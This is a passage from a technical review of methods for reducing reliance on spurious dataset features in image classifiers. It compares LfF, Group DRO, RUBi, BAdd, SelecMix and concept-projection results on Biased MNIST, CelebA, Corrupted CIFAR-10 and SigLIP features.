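The gains depend on the dataset. Hwang's group also tested four combinations of age, gender and race on UTKFace, another set of face photographs. LfF did 6 to 11 points worse than a vanilla model in all four, while SelecMix did 0.1 to 2.9 points better. Both methods assume that the network learns the bias feature first. Hwang's group warns that SelecMix could increase reliance on the bias when this assumption is false. They also caution that their main datasets were constructed in a way that makes it true.

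### Seven biases at once

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested seven methods with the same network architecture on each dataset. They built a harder dataset, also called Biased MNIST, in which the digit to recognize occupies one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven features can predict it:

- the background colour
- the digit's colour
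- the digit's position
- the shapes in the other cells
- the colour of those shapes
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each feature takes the value associated with the digit in 70% of training images and one of nine other values in the rest. In the test set, every feature is unrelated to the digit.

Five of the methods use bias labels: Group DRO, RUBi, IRM (with each group as an environment), group upweighting and LNL. Group upweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. LNL ("learning not to learn") trains the network's features so that a second network can't predict the bias from them. The other two methods, LfF and spectral decoupling, don't use bias labels. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs so that a dominant feature is less likely to crowd out the others.

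For CelebA and the digits, the table gives accuracy with all groups weighted equally. For GQA-OOD, a dataset of questions about images, it gives the average of accuracy on common and rare answers. In the "one label" column, the methods that use bias labels received one of the seven features at a time, and the figure is the average over seven experiments.

| Method | CelebA (blond hair) | Digits, one label | Digits, all seven labels | GQA-OOD |
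|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 80.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | 87.4% | 30.1% | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| LNL | 79.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% | 28.6% |
| IRM | 79.8% | 38.7% | 21.8% | 39.3% |
| LfF | 77.8% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

No method does well in every test. LfF is best on the digits by a wide margin but worse than the vanilla model on CelebA. When given labels for all seven features, RUBi and LNL do no better than guessing among ten digits. Group upweighting's accuracy recovers, probably because seven features have so many combinations that most groups contain a single image. Most images then get the same weight, much as in ordinary training.

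Shrestha and colleagues write that all the methods using bias labels did worse than the vanilla model on the digits, but RUBi did better with two of the labels. It scored 49.5% with the colour of the surrounding shapes and 47.9% with the background colour, compared with the vanilla model's 42.0%. Its average is low because it scored only 24.0% with the digit's colour.

That last experiment also shows what can happen to unlabelled biases. The vanilla model was 35.9 points more accurate on images where the digit had its usual colour than on the others. RUBi reduced this gap to 4.3 points. But the corresponding gap for the surrounding shapes grew from 30.0 to 37.1 points, so the network seems to have replaced one bias with another.

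Ordinary convolutional networks made little use of the digit's position, with gaps of 2.2 to 8.7 points. When Shrestha's group added layers that give the network coordinates, the gaps rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. This supports ReBias's premise that architecture can limit which bias features a network uses.

Shrestha and colleagues did not test HEX, ReBias or product-of-experts training, all of which existed at the time. They also did not test gradient penalties. Controllable feature whitening, CMID, classifier orthogonalization, DivDis and D-BAT came later. Of the methods they tested, LNL is the most similar to the independence methods, because it minimizes the mutual information between a network's features and the bias. Its failure suggests that removing several biases at once is hard, but the other methods might behave differently.

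### The choice of tuning data

Every method has settings that someone must choose, usually by measuring accuracy on validation data. Shrestha's group varied the weight of each group in that measurement:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Here p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group. At α = 1, common groups count more, as they do in training. At α = 0, all groups count equally, and at α = −1, rare groups count most.

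Suppose a common group makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%. Model A scores 95% on the common group and 50% on the rare one, while model B scores 85% and 80%.

| α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| 0 | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| −1 | 54.5% | 80.5% |

Someone who tunes on ordinary validation data would choose model A, although model B is far better on the rare group.

Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method on CelebA with different learning rates and weight penalties, then selected versions using values of α from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, the three methods that use bias labels and had improved on the vanilla model. It varied least for LNL and IRM, neither of which had improved on the vanilla model.

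LfF was also sensitive to the exponent on p used to train the biased network. With the standard value of 0.7, it reached 86% on blond men but did badly on the other groups, and Shrestha's group could not reproduce its published results. A value of 0.1 gave the best balanced accuracy. On the digits, the group found that most methods worked well only with one combination of learning rate and weight penalty.

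A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the data used for tuning.

### BAdd: supplying the bias features during training

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *BAdd*, give the network the bias features during training instead of penalizing it for using them. The method has three steps:

1. Use bias labels to obtain a feature vector b that represents the bias feature, either by training a network to detect it or by converting the labels directly.
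2. Add b to the main network's features h just before the final layer, and train the main network on the ordinary task.
3. Remove b and retrain the final layer on h alone.

With b available, the network can classify bias-aligned images without learning the bias feature in h. Those images then have a small loss, so most of the gradient for h comes from bias-conflicting images.

BAdd is closely related to product-of-experts training. Its final layer is linear, so the scores are W(h + b) + ρ = Wh + Wb + ρ, where W contains the layer's weights and ρ its constants. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the corresponding probabilities and rescaling the result. The main difference is that BAdd applies the same weights to both sets of features and learns them during training, whereas the standard product of experts uses a frozen biased model's predictions.

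Sarridis and colleagues compared BAdd with other methods on Bahng's original coloured-background digits. EnD, like BAdd, uses bias labels.

| Match rate in training | Vanilla | ReBias | LfF | EnD | BAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 90.8% | 88.4% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| 99.7% | 62.5% | 65.8% | 63.7% | 82.7% | 96.3% |
| 99.9% | 11.8% | 26.5% | 15.3% | 59.5% | 91.7% |

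BAdd scores much higher than ReBias, although it needs bias labels, which ReBias doesn't. FairKL, which also uses bias labels, comes close to BAdd, scoring 90.5% in the hardest setting. At the 99.7% match rate, ReBias beats vanilla training by only 3 points, even less than in Chakraborty and Das's rerun, because the vanilla model does much better in this comparison.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 allows a comparison with whitening, though across separate papers:

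| Bias-conflicting share | SelecMix with LfF | Whitening, vanilla encoder | Whitening, SelecMix encoder | BAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 32.1% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| 1% | 43.7% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 42.7% |
| 2% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| 5% | 57.0% | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

BAdd beats whitening that starts from a vanilla encoder but usually loses to whitening that starts from a SelecMix encoder. Sarridis's group did not include SelecMix in their comparison. SelecMix beats BAdd in the first three rows without using bias labels, which suggests that varied training examples matter more than bias labels when bias-conflicting images are rare.

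BAdd's results with two biases are stronger. When background colour and digit colour each matched the digit 99% of the time, BAdd scored 69.5%, the next best method 42.0% and the vanilla model 25.5%. On Waterbirds, BAdd's worst-group accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 84.3% for CMID and 85.6% for DivDis, which used bias labels only for model selection.

### SwordBench: detecting a concept is not enough

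Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested a simple way to make image features orthogonal to a concept such as a watermark. They kept a large pretrained network frozen, found a direction v of length 1 that represents the concept, and removed that direction from each feature vector h:

h̄ = h − (vᵀh)v

The result has a dot product of zero with v. A small classifier trained on the original features then classifies the altered ones.

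"Steering disparity" is measured on pairs of images with and without the concept. It is the share of the accuracy lost to the concept that the projection fails to recover. If a classifier scores 90% on clean images, 60% on watermarked ones and 81% on watermarked ones after the projection, the disparity is (90 − 81)/(90 − 60) = 0.3. Zero means full recovery, 1 means no improvement, and a value above 1 means the projection made things worse.

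The next table shows results for SigLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. The F1 score measures how well a direction detects the concept, where 1 is perfect. The support vector machine (SVM) finds the direction that best separates images with the concept from images without it. LAT finds the main direction of the differences between paired images.

| How the direction was found | "Husky" watermark on cats: F1 | Disparity | Shot noise: F1 | Disparity |
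|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Difference between averages | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| LAT | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

The projection can improve classification, but detecting a feature well doesn't guarantee that removing its direction will help. LAT removes the watermark's effect best even though it is the worst at detecting the watermark. The SVM detects shot noise perfectly, but removing the direction it finds doesn't restore any accuracy. Noise probably changes the features in many directions and destroys information about the object, which no projection can restore.

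Removing a concept can also damage unrelated predictions. In one test, researchers predicted gender from CelebA faces after removing each of 39 other attributes in turn. They measured the loss of accuracy on faces that lacked the attribute, where removal should have no effect. With features from DINOv2, another pretrained network, accuracy fell by an average of 15.3 points for directions based on the difference between averages, but only 0.02 points for SVM directions.

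This is likely because many attributes correlate with gender. Nearly everyone with a moustache in the training set is a man, so the difference between the average faces with and without one is partly a difference between men and women. Removing that direction removes some of the core feature, much as a marginal penalty does.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured recovery only on artificially altered images, and they left out *LEACE*, the more thorough method of linear removal. The results are most relevant to HEX and whitening, which also remove linear dependence, but SwordBench does not test either method.

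### Methods with few or no outside tests

Independent researchers, including Benoit's group, have tested DivDis and D-BAT. There is no known independent comparison that includes CMID or classifier orthogonalization, though one may exist. The available benchmark results for those two methods therefore come from their inventors' experiments.

Newer comparisons often leave out independence methods entirely. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 15 competing methods, including JTT and Group DRO, but no independence methods. It also uses results from the original papers where possible.

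A method that does well in an independent test on one dataset may not do well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods' worst-group accuracies across several benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, another image dataset.
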